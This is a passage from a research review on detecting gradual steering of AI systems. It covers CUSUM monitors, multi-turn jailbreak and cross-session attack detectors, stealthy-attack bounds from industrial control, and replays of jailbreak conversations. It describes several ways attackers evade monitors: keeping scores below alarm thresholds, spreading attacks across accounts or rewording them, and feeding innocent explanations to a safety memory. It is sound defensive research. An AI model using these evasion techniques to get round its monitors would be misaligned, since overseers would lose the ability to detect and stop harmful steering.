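CUSUM has to be designed around an assumption about what scores look like during steering, and a defender usually has to guess. In the table, an attacker who shifts scores by 0.1 goes unnoticed for about 1,490 steps against a monitor designed for a shift of 0.5, and gets about six times as far as the faster attacker. Designing for the smaller shift delays detection of the fast attacker by 38 steps but catches the slow one nearly 900 steps sooner, so it makes sense to design for the slowest steering that could do real harm. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) develops this idea for whole families of possible distributions,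 and says such a test should be slower than one built for the true distributions.

The formula also treats scores as independent, but scores in a conversation are correlated because each message follows from the last. Ten similar messages in a row provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones, so the true delay is longer than the formula's estimate.

Another assumption is that the size of the shift does not depend on the monitor. Ramtin and colleagues consider an attacker who knows $F$ and makes the shift smaller as the defender makes false alarms rarer. The delay can then grow in proportion to $F$ rather than to its logarithm.

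The most basic requirement is that steering affects the score. If it doesn't, $D$ is zero and adding up the scores achieves nothing, as with the rewards in the camera example.

### Better scores or better sums

A running total can use only the information in the scores. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much the running total and the scores each contribute in a related task, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. The test used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of them with invented material. Each monitor used 33 features of every token and had one false alarm per 100 tokens.

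A simple linear classifier that scored each token separately took 30.8 tokens to raise the alarm. A better per-token classifier took 17.9. Adding a running total to it cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens, and replacing it with a network that processes the tokens in sequence brought the delay to 11.5. About two thirds of the total improvement came from the better per-token classifier and about a quarter from the running total.

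These delays count only the cases a monitor caught. The fastest monitor caught 24% of cases and the better per-token classifier caught 40%, so the fastest monitor may look faster partly because it caught only easier cases. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Lorden's formula gives a limit of about 1.3 tokens. Itkin traced most of the gap to the score, which captured 0.78 units of information per token out of an estimated 3.5 in the features. Neither rescaling the score nor adding features that contained new information made a difference. The study is about errors that nobody is trying to hide, so it probably understates the difficulty of detecting deliberate steering.

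### A running total for conversations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to multi-turn jailbreaks, using an add-on to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight chat model. Before each reply, a small network turns the model's internal activity at a layer associated with refusals into a risk score between 0 and 1. The add-on converts this score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero.

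When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream simulates the next three turns of the conversation eight times, using typical user messages from past attacks, to predict how the risk would develop. It does the same with messages from harmless conversations. If the attack messages would raise the total much more than the harmless ones, SafeDream triggers the alarm early.

The main test used about 30,000 attack conversations of around five turns each. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic, so the monitor couldn't identify attacks by topic alone. The test measured timing as the number of turns from the alarm to the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful. A negative number means the alarm came after that reply.

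| Method | Turns of warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| SafeDream without the running total | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| SafeDream without simulated continuations | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| SafeDream with simulated attacks only | 1.01 | 25.6% |
| TARS, a model retrained to refuse | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| SelfDefend, a per-turn classifier | −0.07 | 22.0% |
| WildGuard, a per-turn classifier | −0.53 | 22.4% |

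SafeDream gave more warning than any of the baselines, which were five per-turn classifiers and three retrained models. On two smaller collections of attacks, it gave 1.20 and 1.06 turns of warning, with false alarms in 6.6% and 8.0% of conversations. The comparison with the per-turn classifiers is a little unfair, because some of them, including WildGuard, judged the model's replies and so could react only after a reply was harmful.

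The running total reduced false alarms, but SafeDream caught more attacks without it (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and caught them sooner. Yan and colleagues did not adjust the two versions to the same false-alarm rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the running total helps by the theory's standard.

There is better evidence that the order of turns matters. SafeDream's network scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 91% of the time, but only 63% of the time when the team shuffled the turns. A network that judged turns separately did so 52% of the time, little better than guessing. These results also make it less likely that the monitor merely recognised GPT-4o's writing style.

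The warning time depends heavily on what counts as harm. If a flag from a single classifier is enough, SafeDream's alarm comes 1.53 turns late on average. The false-alarm rate is also much higher than in the worked example. False alarms occurred in 7.9% of five-turn conversations, or about one every 63 turns. At that rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 79,000 of them. All the attacks came from existing collections, so no attacker could adapt to the monitor.

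### Guaranteeing the share of attacks stopped

In CUSUM theory, the developer fixes the false-alarm rate and then minimizes the detection delay. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does roughly the reverse. The developer chooses what share of attacks the monitor must stop in time, and the false-alarm rate then depends on the quality of the scores.

Conf-Guard requires a set of example attack conversations in which someone has marked the first harmful reply. It ends a conversation when the conversation's safety score falls to a threshold, which it sets just strict enough to stop slightly more than the required share of the example attacks. To guarantee 90%, it has to stop 55 of 60 examples, or all 15 if there are only 15. It then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack before the user sees a harmful reply, whatever the distribution of the scores.

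The guarantee holds if the new attack is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, which removes one difficulty with CUSUM. But an attacker who invents a new method breaks the exchangeability assumption. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. A monitor that ends every conversation immediately would also satisfy the guarantee, so a monitor's usefulness depends on how few false refusals it makes.

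The researchers compared Conf-Guard with existing safety classifiers, allowing each to end 5% of harmless conversations. On four sets of attacks written by language models, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks still succeeded against Conf-Guard. Attacks based on human attackers' prompts were much harder to stop. On one set of these, 19.8% succeeded against Conf-Guard and 31.4% against the best competing classifier. On the other, where the target model had been instructed to comply more readily, the rates were 47.2% and 56.2%.

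Conf-Guard gives weaker support for adding up evidence than its purpose suggests, because it doesn't sum its scores over the conversation. Each score combines a classifier's verdict with a measure of how unusual the latest turn is. Giving a monitor the history also helps only if the monitor can use it. When the team tested one classifier, Llama Guard 3, with and without the earlier turns, it did worse with them on five of the six sets. On one of those, the share of successful attacks rose from 47.6% to 73.1%.

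### Learning how to combine turns

Training a monitor on whole conversations is one way to make it use the history. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a two-level classifier on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The first level summarises each turn separately. The second processes the summaries in order and can also use individual words from any turn. This takes much less compute than processing the entire conversation as one long text.

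The test set had 14,038 conversations, averaging nine turns. The classifier caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, caught 78.3% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe conversations. A Llama model that read only the last four turns caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks.

The most informative comparison kept the first level and replaced the second with a plain average of the turn summaries. Detection fell to 75.6%, and false alarms rose to 4.6%. An average gives every turn equal weight, so one revealing message among many harmless ones has little effect. A learned combination can give such a message more weight, or recognise that a user has returned to a request the model refused earlier. CUSUM can do either only if the score for each turn already reflects it.

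Hu and colleagues do not report how early the classifier could have raised an alarm. The classifier reads the conversation up to the last user message, which may come after harmful replies. Several kinds of synthetic attack appear in both the training and test data, although the team removed overlapping conversations. The results show that the classifier recognises known kinds of jailbreak well, but not whether it does so in time.

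### Evidence spread across accounts

A user can separate later steps from earlier evidence by starting a new conversation or opening another account. To study this, Brown and colleagues built an attack system in which one model divides a hacking task among others, giving each only a small, apparently ordinary piece. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor that read one transcript at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught an attack that kept all the pieces in a single conversation.

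Their own monitor first scores each request as usual, then groups it with similar requests from all accounts. If the sum of a group's highest scores exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the related transcripts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Like CUSUM, this lets several moderate scores trigger an alarm, but it adds scores across similar requests instead of over time. Most requests never reach the slower second stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

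The team hid attacks among harmless coding and web-browsing conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75%, with false alarms in 2.7%. With a hundred times as many, the monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both with false alarms in 1.5%. Detection becomes harder as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider would have far more of it than these tests used.

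The new monitor also detected attacks sooner. In one setting with the heavier traffic, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect an attack, compared with 37.2 for the standard monitor, counting a missed attack at its full length. That is nearly a third fewer, but 25 harmful steps can still do a lot of damage.

Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months with full access to its workings. They found that superficial rewording could spread an attack over neighbouring groups and delay the review, so the team made the monitor examine several related groups together. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same attempt. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off.

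A language model can miss attacks spread across sessions even when it has the full record. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested monitors on two sets of 54 scenarios, the second of which included attacks reworded so that no single session gave them away. A monitor that read each session separately and one that read the full record each caught about half as large a share of attacks in the second set as in the first. The record was well within the model's length limit, so the problem was finding the relevant pieces among everything else.

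Only a third version, which kept the 50 most suspicious fragments, did about as well on both sets. These are early results, because the benchmark is small and uses models from a single company with untuned prompts, and its author works for a security firm. The complete record also makes the monitor a target for steering, because fragments that are harmless in separate sessions can combine into an instruction to the model that reads them.

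### A separate memory for safety

ShadowMem, the system from the paper with the office example, selects what to keep by rewriting its notes at every step. A small language model fills two roles. In the first, it keeps a short record of the user's apparent intent, any warning signs and any resemblance to known attacks. In the second, it reads this record before each action and approves or blocks the action. The agent still uses its own memory for the task and never reads the safety notes.

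In tests with chains of individually harmless requests, ShadowMem reduced the share of successful attacks from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. A judge that received the same kind of training but read the whole history without notes let through 16.7% of attacks and allowed 77.8% of harmless tasks. It also processed nearly twice as much text. The untrained version of ShadowMem blocked everything, so the notes were useless without training.

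The reported attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test of only 24 attacks. If so, 8.3% is two attacks and 16.7% is four. ShadowMem also performed better in a separate, larger set of tests, in which attackers hid instructions in material that the agent read. It stopped every attack of the most persistent kind, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against undefended agents. With ShadowMem, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by less than two percentage points, averaged over the three agents tested.

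ShadowMem gives little warning. In the tests with chains of requests, its alarm came on average 0.06 turns before the harmful action, so it usually reacted to the action itself. That timing is enough when one identifiable action does the harm and the judge can block it in time. It would help less in a case like the Go ring, where the position is lost by the time the capture becomes obvious.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the defence. Attackers who knew how ShadowMem worked succeeded 12.5% of the time, and 25% of the time when they also had access to its notes and a stronger model to plan the attack. In one successful attack, they supplied an innocent explanation for each fact before ShadowMem recorded it. ShadowMem recorded the warning signs correctly but then dismissed them because it could not check the explanations.

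## The case for limiting how far undetected steering can go

An attacker who knows how a monitor works can keep every signal just below the alarm level. Engineers who study attacks on power grids, water systems and factories plan for this attacker. They assume that some steering will always go unnoticed, calculate the worst state it can cause, and try to design the system so that even that state is safe.

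At a computer-security conference in 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argued in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that many published detection schemes did not limit the damage from stealthy attacks. They proposed a way to measure this damage and related it to the number of false alarms an operator will accept. The accompanying poster, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots this damage against the frequency of false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one lets an undetected attacker do less damage. A detector can catch a high share of attacks in a test and still let an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold do unlimited damage.

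### Two ways to stay hidden

The evaluator in these studies is an estimator, a program that works out the state of a plant from sensor readings and a mathematical model. If an attacker forges the readings, the estimate becomes wrong. The controller then acts on the wrong estimate and changes the plant's actual state.

At each step the estimator predicts the next reading. The residual is the reading it receives minus the reading it predicted:

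$$r_t = y_t - \hat y_t$$

With one sensor, a common monitor raises an alarm when $r_t^2/\sigma^2 > \alpha$, where $r_t$ is the residual at time $t$, $\sigma$ is its normal standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is the alarm threshold. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), defines an attack as stealthy if it never takes the monitor's score above the threshold. The undetected reachable set contains every state an attacker can bring about without setting off the alarm.

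Random noise also pushes the score over the threshold sometimes, so the monitor raises false alarms even when nobody is attacking the plant. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares two options this leaves the attacker. One, the "zero-alarm" attack, keeps every score at or below the threshold, but this also stops the false alarms. If a monitor normally raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, independently of one another, the chance of 100 steps in a row without one is about 0.6%, so an operator might notice that the alarms have stopped.

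A "hidden" attack crosses the threshold on exactly 5% of steps, matching the normal rate. The monitor records only that the score was too high, not by how much, so the attacker can push as hard as it likes on those steps. The set of states it can reach undetected is therefore unbounded.

In simulations, Hashemi and colleagues found that the set of states reached by hidden attacks grew distinctly only when the attacker's rare large scores were 10 or 100 times the threshold. An operator who looked at the size of each alarm as well as the number of alarms would have a good chance of noticing scores that large.

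Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, suggest also checking the residual's average and variance. If the attacker has to keep both normal, the score $r_t^2/\sigma^2$ must average 1, so it can exceed 25 on at most one step in 25, and 50 on at most one step in 50. This restores a limit, but a loose one, because with ordinary noise the score would exceed 25 only about once in 1.7 million steps.

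### A worked example with one variable

How much damage a zero-alarm attack can do depends on what happens to each small error afterwards. Let $e_t$ be the estimator's error, and suppose the monitor restricts the attacker's push $p_t$ to at most 1 in either direction:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + p_t, \qquad |p_t| \le 1$$

The number $a$ is the share of the error that remains at the next step if nobody pushes. An attacker who starts from zero and always pushes as hard as possible in the same direction produces, after $T$ steps, an error of

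$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}$$

| $a$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

With $a = 0.9$, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the attacker can add at most 1. These amounts are equal when the error is 10, so the error approaches 10 but never exceeds it. With $a = 1$, the error doesn't shrink, and it grows by 1 per step for as long as the attacker continues.

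Suppose the plant becomes dangerous at an error of 12. With $a = 0.9$, it is safe from this attacker forever, even if nobody notices the attack. If the danger starts at 8, the attacker reaches that error in 16 steps.

For $a$ below 1, the limit is the largest push divided by $1-a$. The designer can halve it by halving the push the monitor lets through, or by making the environment correct itself faster, with $a = 0.8$ instead of 0.9. The first option can cause many more false alarms. Murguia and Ruths give thresholds of 6.63 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 1.64 for a rate of 20%. The largest residual that goes unnoticed is the square root of the threshold, so it falls from 2.58 standard deviations to 1.28, about half, while false alarms become twenty times as frequent. If $a = 1$, there is no limit, and halving the push only doubles the number of steps the attacker needs. A sequential monitor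 such as CUSUM restricts the average push instead of each push, but small pushes still add up in the same way.

If an attacker can forge all the sensor readings, only the plant's own tendency to settle counts towards $a$. The estimator normally reduces its error by comparing its predictions with the readings, but the attacker can cancel this correction. A tank has a tendency to settle if it drains faster when it is fuller, but not if a pump empties it at constant speed. Both papers restrict their analysis to plants that settle on their own, because otherwise the undetected reachable set can be infinite.

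### Computing the set for a whole plant

A real plant has many variables that affect each other, and computing the exact set is usually impractical. Engineers instead look for an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that is certain to contain it. Let $x_t$ be the plant's deviation from normal and $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape and its inside is the region where $V(x) \le 1$. They search for a $P$, and a number $b$ between 0 and 1, such that every permitted push satisfies

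$$V(x_{t+1}) \le b\,V(x_t) + (1-b)\,\frac{\|p_t\|^2}{p_{\max}^2}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers that are both at most 1 while the plant is inside the ellipsoid, so the plant can't leave. In the one-variable example, $V = e^2/100$ and $b = 0.9$ satisfy the condition and give the exact limit of 10. For linear systems, a standard optimisation program can find the smallest such ellipsoid for each $b$.

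Hashemi and colleagues used a second method, which follows the set of possible pushes forward in time and adds up the results, like the sum above. In their two-variable simulation, both methods fitted the states reached by zero-alarm attacks fairly closely, and the second fitted slightly better. The first has the advantage that engineers can also use it to redesign the controller.

Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, applied the first method to a simulated plant with three sensors. They assumed noise stays within known bounds, so their monitor has no false alarms for an attacker to imitate. They calculated the ellipsoid's volume and its distance from a set of critical states, where the plant would be unsafe. A negative distance means the ellipsoid overlaps that set.

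| Sensors the attacker controls | Volume | Distance to critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 454 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 219 | 8.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 | −2.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 280 | 6.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,063 | −6.7 |
| All three | 4,300 | −23.0 |

The ellipsoid for an attacker who controls all three sensors is 9 to 29 times as large as for an attacker who controls one. But which sensors the attacker controls matters as much as how many. If the operator can protect only one sensor, it should be sensor 2, because an attacker with the other two can't reach a critical state. Volume is also an incomplete measure of risk, because the ellipsoid for sensor 3 is larger than the one for sensor 1 but stays slightly further from danger.

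Only the positive distances are conclusive, because an ellipsoid can be larger than the true set and may therefore overlap with the critical states even if no attack reaches them. Murguia and colleagues make this point, but in discussing the table they treat the negative distances as proof that successful attacks exist.

Redesigning the controller and monitor reduced the volume by 67% to 88% in the three cases illustrated. With sensors 2 and 3 under attack, the distance rose from −6.7 to 9.7, enough to guarantee safety. With all three sensors under attack, it improved by 92%, but a small overlap remained.

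A controller that ignored its sensors would give the attacker no influence, but it would be useless, so the redesign must also meet a performance requirement for normal operation. Such a requirement can still leave a lot of room to reduce the sensors' influence. In a two-variable example, Murguia and Ruths found an estimator that gave the sensor about a ninth as much weight for one variable and less than a fortieth as much for the other, and still met the original limit on how strongly noise affects the residual. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) continues this work by choosing, among equivalent ways of implementing a controller, the one that minimises the ellipsoid.

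The same sets work less well as alarms. Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, simulated a plant with three connected tanks. They calculated which control signals were compatible with a safe plant under stealthy attack, and raised an alarm when the actual signal fell outside that range. The alarm caught two of three attacks that the ordinary fault detector had missed, but only about 17 and 30 seconds after the plant had left its safe range. The team had deliberately chosen a fault detector that let many attacks through, so its misses are unsurprising. The late alarms follow from the method, because an ellipsoid that is too large makes an alarm more permissive, even though it makes a design more cautious.

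### Where nobody has the equations

These guarantees depend on knowing how the plant behaves. According to Anand and colleagues, the usual assumptions are that the plant follows known linear equations, that its noise follows a bell curve, and that the attacker knows all of this. The last assumption is cautious, and Hashemi and colleagues compare it to designing a building for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake. The other two carry more risk, because the guarantees don't cover any relevant variable left out of the calculation.

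According to Anand and colleagues, an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter both the sensor readings and the commands to the machinery can make an attack provably undetectable. Even a monitor with a perfect model of the system then places no limit on the damage.

Researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) studies what stealthy attacks can reach when the defender doesn't know the true distribution of the noise. The weighted-average argument above also works for nonlinear systems, but it requires finding a suitable $V$ and proving that the inequality holds for every state and every push.

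Nobody knows how to limit how far undetected steering can take a conversation. No equation gives the conversation's next state, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two conversations. A developer could use a language model to predict the user's next message and treat surprise as a residual, but limiting surprise would not limit where the conversation can go. In a computer environment, a single permitted command can delete a year's work, so there may be no useful bound on the effect of one action either.

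Developers can still ask skilled attackers to get as far as possible without triggering an alarm. That gives a lower bound on the undetected reachable set, since a better attacker might get further. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which the ellipsoid provides.

### What could carry over

Self-correction can limit steering whether or not the system's equations are linear. In the dragged detector from the first section, honest data pull the average back, so an attacker who supplies only part of the data can't shift it without limit.

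Many environments where AI systems work have little self-correction. Stones on a Go board stay until they are captured, boxes stay where the agent pushes them, and a chatbot's earlier messages normally remain in its context. These cases resemble $a = 1$, where small steps can add up indefinitely. The control papers don't test any of the following measures on an AI system, so these are inferences from the arithmetic.

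Periodic resets can limit the error when nothing else corrects it. If each step adds at most 1 and none of the error fades on its own, a full reset every 8 steps limits it to 8. The reset has to cover everything that carries the effect, including saved files and long-term memory. If a fifth of the error remains after each reset, the limit rises to 10, and if all of it remains, there is no limit. Resets also destroy useful context.

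Irreversible actions need a different limit, because no reset can undo them. If an agent needs a person's approval to permanently delete more than 20 files, it can destroy at most 20 without approval, whatever its monitor misses. The cap has to apply to the total, since a cap of 20 files an hour would allow 480 a day. It limits only the number of files lost, and one file may matter more than all the others.

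Corrections should also rely on information that the attacker can't change, like the protected sensor in the three-sensor plant. A reviewer who checks an agent's work against the original documents can correct a false impression that the agent's summaries have built up, but one who reads only the summaries is in the same position as the estimator whose readings are all forged.

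## Does the route matter, or only the state it ends in?

Supporters of repair see steering as a series of steps to a state that the evaluator misjudges. If that state misleads the evaluator by itself, developers can test individual states, correct the evaluator where it fails, and ignore the route. Supporters of sequential monitoring and of MONA think the steps matter too, either as evidence or as behaviour that training should not reward. If the sequence matters in a way that no single state shows, testing states one at a time will miss it.

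Multi-turn jailbreaks are a good test case because a researcher can shorten a finished conversation, or put it all into one message, and check whether the model still makes the same mistake.

### Three claims

"Only the final state matters" can mean three different things:

- The final state is enough to cause the error. An evaluator placed directly in that state makes the same mistake.
- Somebody could find the state without the route, for example by searching through single inputs.
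- An attacker could reach the state without the route, by going there directly.

In Go, a ring of stones on the board is enough to mislead KataGo, whoever put it there. But the route matters for finding and reaching that state. A search that added two stones to ordinary games would probably not have found a ring, and no player can build one in a single move.

Each claim matters for a different defence. Repair works only if the final state is enough to make the evaluator wrong, since otherwise there is no state to correct. Testing single states works only if a search can find the bad ones. Resets, caps and sequential monitors have time to act only if the attacker has to reach the bad state gradually.

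### How earlier messages change a judgement

A chat model usually has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. Before each reply it receives the whole transcript, and the reply depends on nothing else:

$$r_t \sim M(\,\cdot \mid q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t)$$

Here $q$ stands for the user's messages, $r$ for the model's replies, and $M$ for the model. If the state is the whole conversation, the first claim is true almost by definition. Any other records kept by the service around the model, such as a monitor's running total, are also part of the state.

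The open question is which parts of the transcript cause the mistake. Earlier text can give the last message a meaning it lacks on its own. For example, "How long does that take?" is harmless after a discussion of baking bread but may not be after a discussion of something dangerous. Earlier text can also change what kind of answer seems appropriate. The same paragraph might be part of a history lesson in one conversation and part of an instruction manual in another.

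### What changes inside the model

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this second effect in a model's internal activity. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own answers. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, and on a version hardened with "circuit breakers", training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to write something harmful.

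For each token it processes, the model computes a list of 4,096 numbers at each layer. The team trained a classifier to tell from these numbers whether a token came from a harmful or harmless answer. The training examples each had only one request and one answer. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on new examples of that kind.

The team then took the final, harmful answer from each of five successful attacks and varied only how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. With more turns, the classifier tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the first earlier turn, although one of the five attacks didn't follow this pattern.

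They also put the whole conversation into a single user message, which removed the markers showing who had written what. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the model generally still gave the harmful answer. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply in every case. So the conversation's content mattered, but its division into turns made almost no difference. Hiding the model's earlier replies raised the share in some attacks but had little effect in others.

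This supports the claim that the final state is enough. It is weaker evidence on whether an attacker could reach that state directly, because the single message included replies that the model itself had written. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker without those replies would have to write them, so they don't consider the single message a practical attack.

Five hand-made attacks on two versions of one model are a small sample. The team acknowledges that the classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it may have reacted to some other difference between those and long conversations.

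Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three small models from different companies against three attack methods. For each model, they subtracted the average internal activity in harmless conversations from the average in harmful ones to get a direction. They then measured how well a conversation's position along that direction separates harmful from harmless conversations.

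They agree with Bullwinkel's team that the conversation history changes how a model represents a request, and that detectors trained on single requests may therefore do worse in conversations. But they found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart with more turns, and concluded that these attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. Compressing a conversation into one message generally weakened the signal, but it had made almost no difference in the earlier study.

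The two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Bullwinkel's team examined the model's answer with a detector trained on single exchanges. The later study found its clearest signal at the end of the user's message, before the model answers, using a direction learned from the final turns of whole conversations. The first detector can classify an answer as harmless while the second classifies the conversation as harmful. The later result also has simpler explanations. Attackers tend to become more explicit towards the end of a conversation, and a direction learned from final turns should work best on late turns.

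The later study suggests that the model has the information needed for a correct judgement, which is encouraging for repair. The direction that separated harmful from harmless conversations was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. This is consistent with the model detecting the harm and answering anyway. But the analysis is correlational, and nobody changed the internal activity to see whether the answers changed.

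### Replaying part of a conversation

A more direct test is to remove part of the route. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took attack conversations produced by two automated methods and deleted the attacker's earliest messages. They sent the remaining messages, word for word, in a new conversation where the model wrote new replies. If $v$ is the attack's original score, $\tilde v_k$ its score when only the last $k$ messages remain, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the "effective horizon" is

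$$H = \min\{\,k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \epsilon\,\}$$

For successful two-message attacks, the average horizon was 73% of the full length with one method and 68% with the other. The horizon of such an attack can only be one message or both, so these averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. For longer attacks, the average horizon was about 50–60% of the full length. In the largest test, 111 successful five-turn attacks needed an average of about 2.6 messages.

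The effect also appeared in failed attacks. Wei's team replayed these up to their best turn, and those that had come within one point of success after five turns needed about 53% of their messages to get that close again.

These figures probably understate slightly how long the route needs to be. Each conversation was replayed once at each possible length, and the horizon was the length of the shortest replay that worked. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a short replay sometimes works by luck. Wei and colleagues recommend repeating the replays for this reason.

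Even so, much of the early conversation was evidently unnecessary once the later messages existed. The replays also produced different replies and a shorter transcript, so the error doesn't depend on one exact state. But the replays still used an average of 2.6 messages rather than one. The team also stresses that the deleted messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask later, so a short replay doesn't show that anyone could have found the attack without them.

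*M2S* (2025) condenses whole conversations into single messages, which often work as well as the originals or better. This is evidence that an attacker can often reach an equivalent state in one step. It doesn't show that the attacker could have found the message without first having the conversation, because each message was condensed from one.

Wei's team also experimented with TurnGate, an existing defence that reads the conversation so far and decides at each turn whether to let it continue. Its training normally credits each decision with the rewards from all later turns. The team limited this to fewer and fewer later turns, and finally to none. At TurnGate's usual threshold for blocking, the versions trained with shorter limits did worse. After the team adjusted the threshold for each version, the differences almost disappeared, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points in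 the main score. This suggests that a defence can learn to judge each state of a conversation without learning from what happens afterwards. It doesn't show that a defence can ignore the history, because TurnGate still read the whole conversation so far.

### Is a conversation just several tries?

Many comparisons report that conversations succeed more often than single messages. A sceptic would reply that a conversation gives the attacker more chances. If one message succeeds with probability $p$ and tries are independent, at least one of $n$ tries succeeds with probability

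$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a single message succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, at least one of five independent messages succeeds 67% of the time. A five-turn attack that works 60% of the time would then be less effective than sending five separate messages, although its success rate is three times that of a single message.

Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 10,389 attack conversations and ran each one up to ten times. With one model and judge, 26.6% succeeded on the first try. If tries were independent, 79% would have succeeded within five, but 66.5% did. Retrying still has a large effect, which has to be measured in each comparison.

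*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that use tools such as email and online shops. In one comparison, which did not hold the number of attempts fixed, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, either all at once or spread over several turns. Spreading them out raised the attackers' success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1. It made little difference against Gemini 3 (41.0% and 43.1%), and Claude 4.5 resisted both versions every time.

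The one-shot attack was a fixed text that announced an important message. In the longer attack, a language model wrote material for each case and could revise it up to five times after seeing how the agent reacted. The comparison therefore varies the attack's length, quality and number of attempts together.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns and the number of rounds the attacker could spend improving its text. Adding turns helped the attacker more than adding rounds, so they concluded that turns matter more. But each extra turn also gives the attacker another message to the agent. Their example, a rise from 0% to about 80% against GPT-4o, starts at zero turns, where there is no attack. A fairer comparison would start at one turn and give the one-turn attacker as many fresh attempts as the multi-turn attacker has turns.

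*MultiBreak* allowed one try for each attack during testing. For the same harmful aims, conversations succeeded more often than single messages written by another automated method, and the gap grew with the number of turns. However, before testing, Song and colleagues had kept only conversations that succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges, and had rewritten promising ones that fell short. They describe no such selection for the single messages.

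The largest reported gap, 44.8 percentage points, comes from the five categories of harm where single messages had done worst. Some of those scores will have been low by chance, so almost any second measurement would have looked better.

A smaller test in the same paper avoids part of this problem. The team used its trained attack models to turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations, without selecting for success. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try.

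| Target model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The advantage is now 3 to 13 points, and going beyond six turns doesn't consistently increase it. A rate of 8% is four successes in 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The single messages were also the original requests, while the conversations came from models trained to write successful attacks. The route may have a real effect, but we can't confidently estimate its size from these results.

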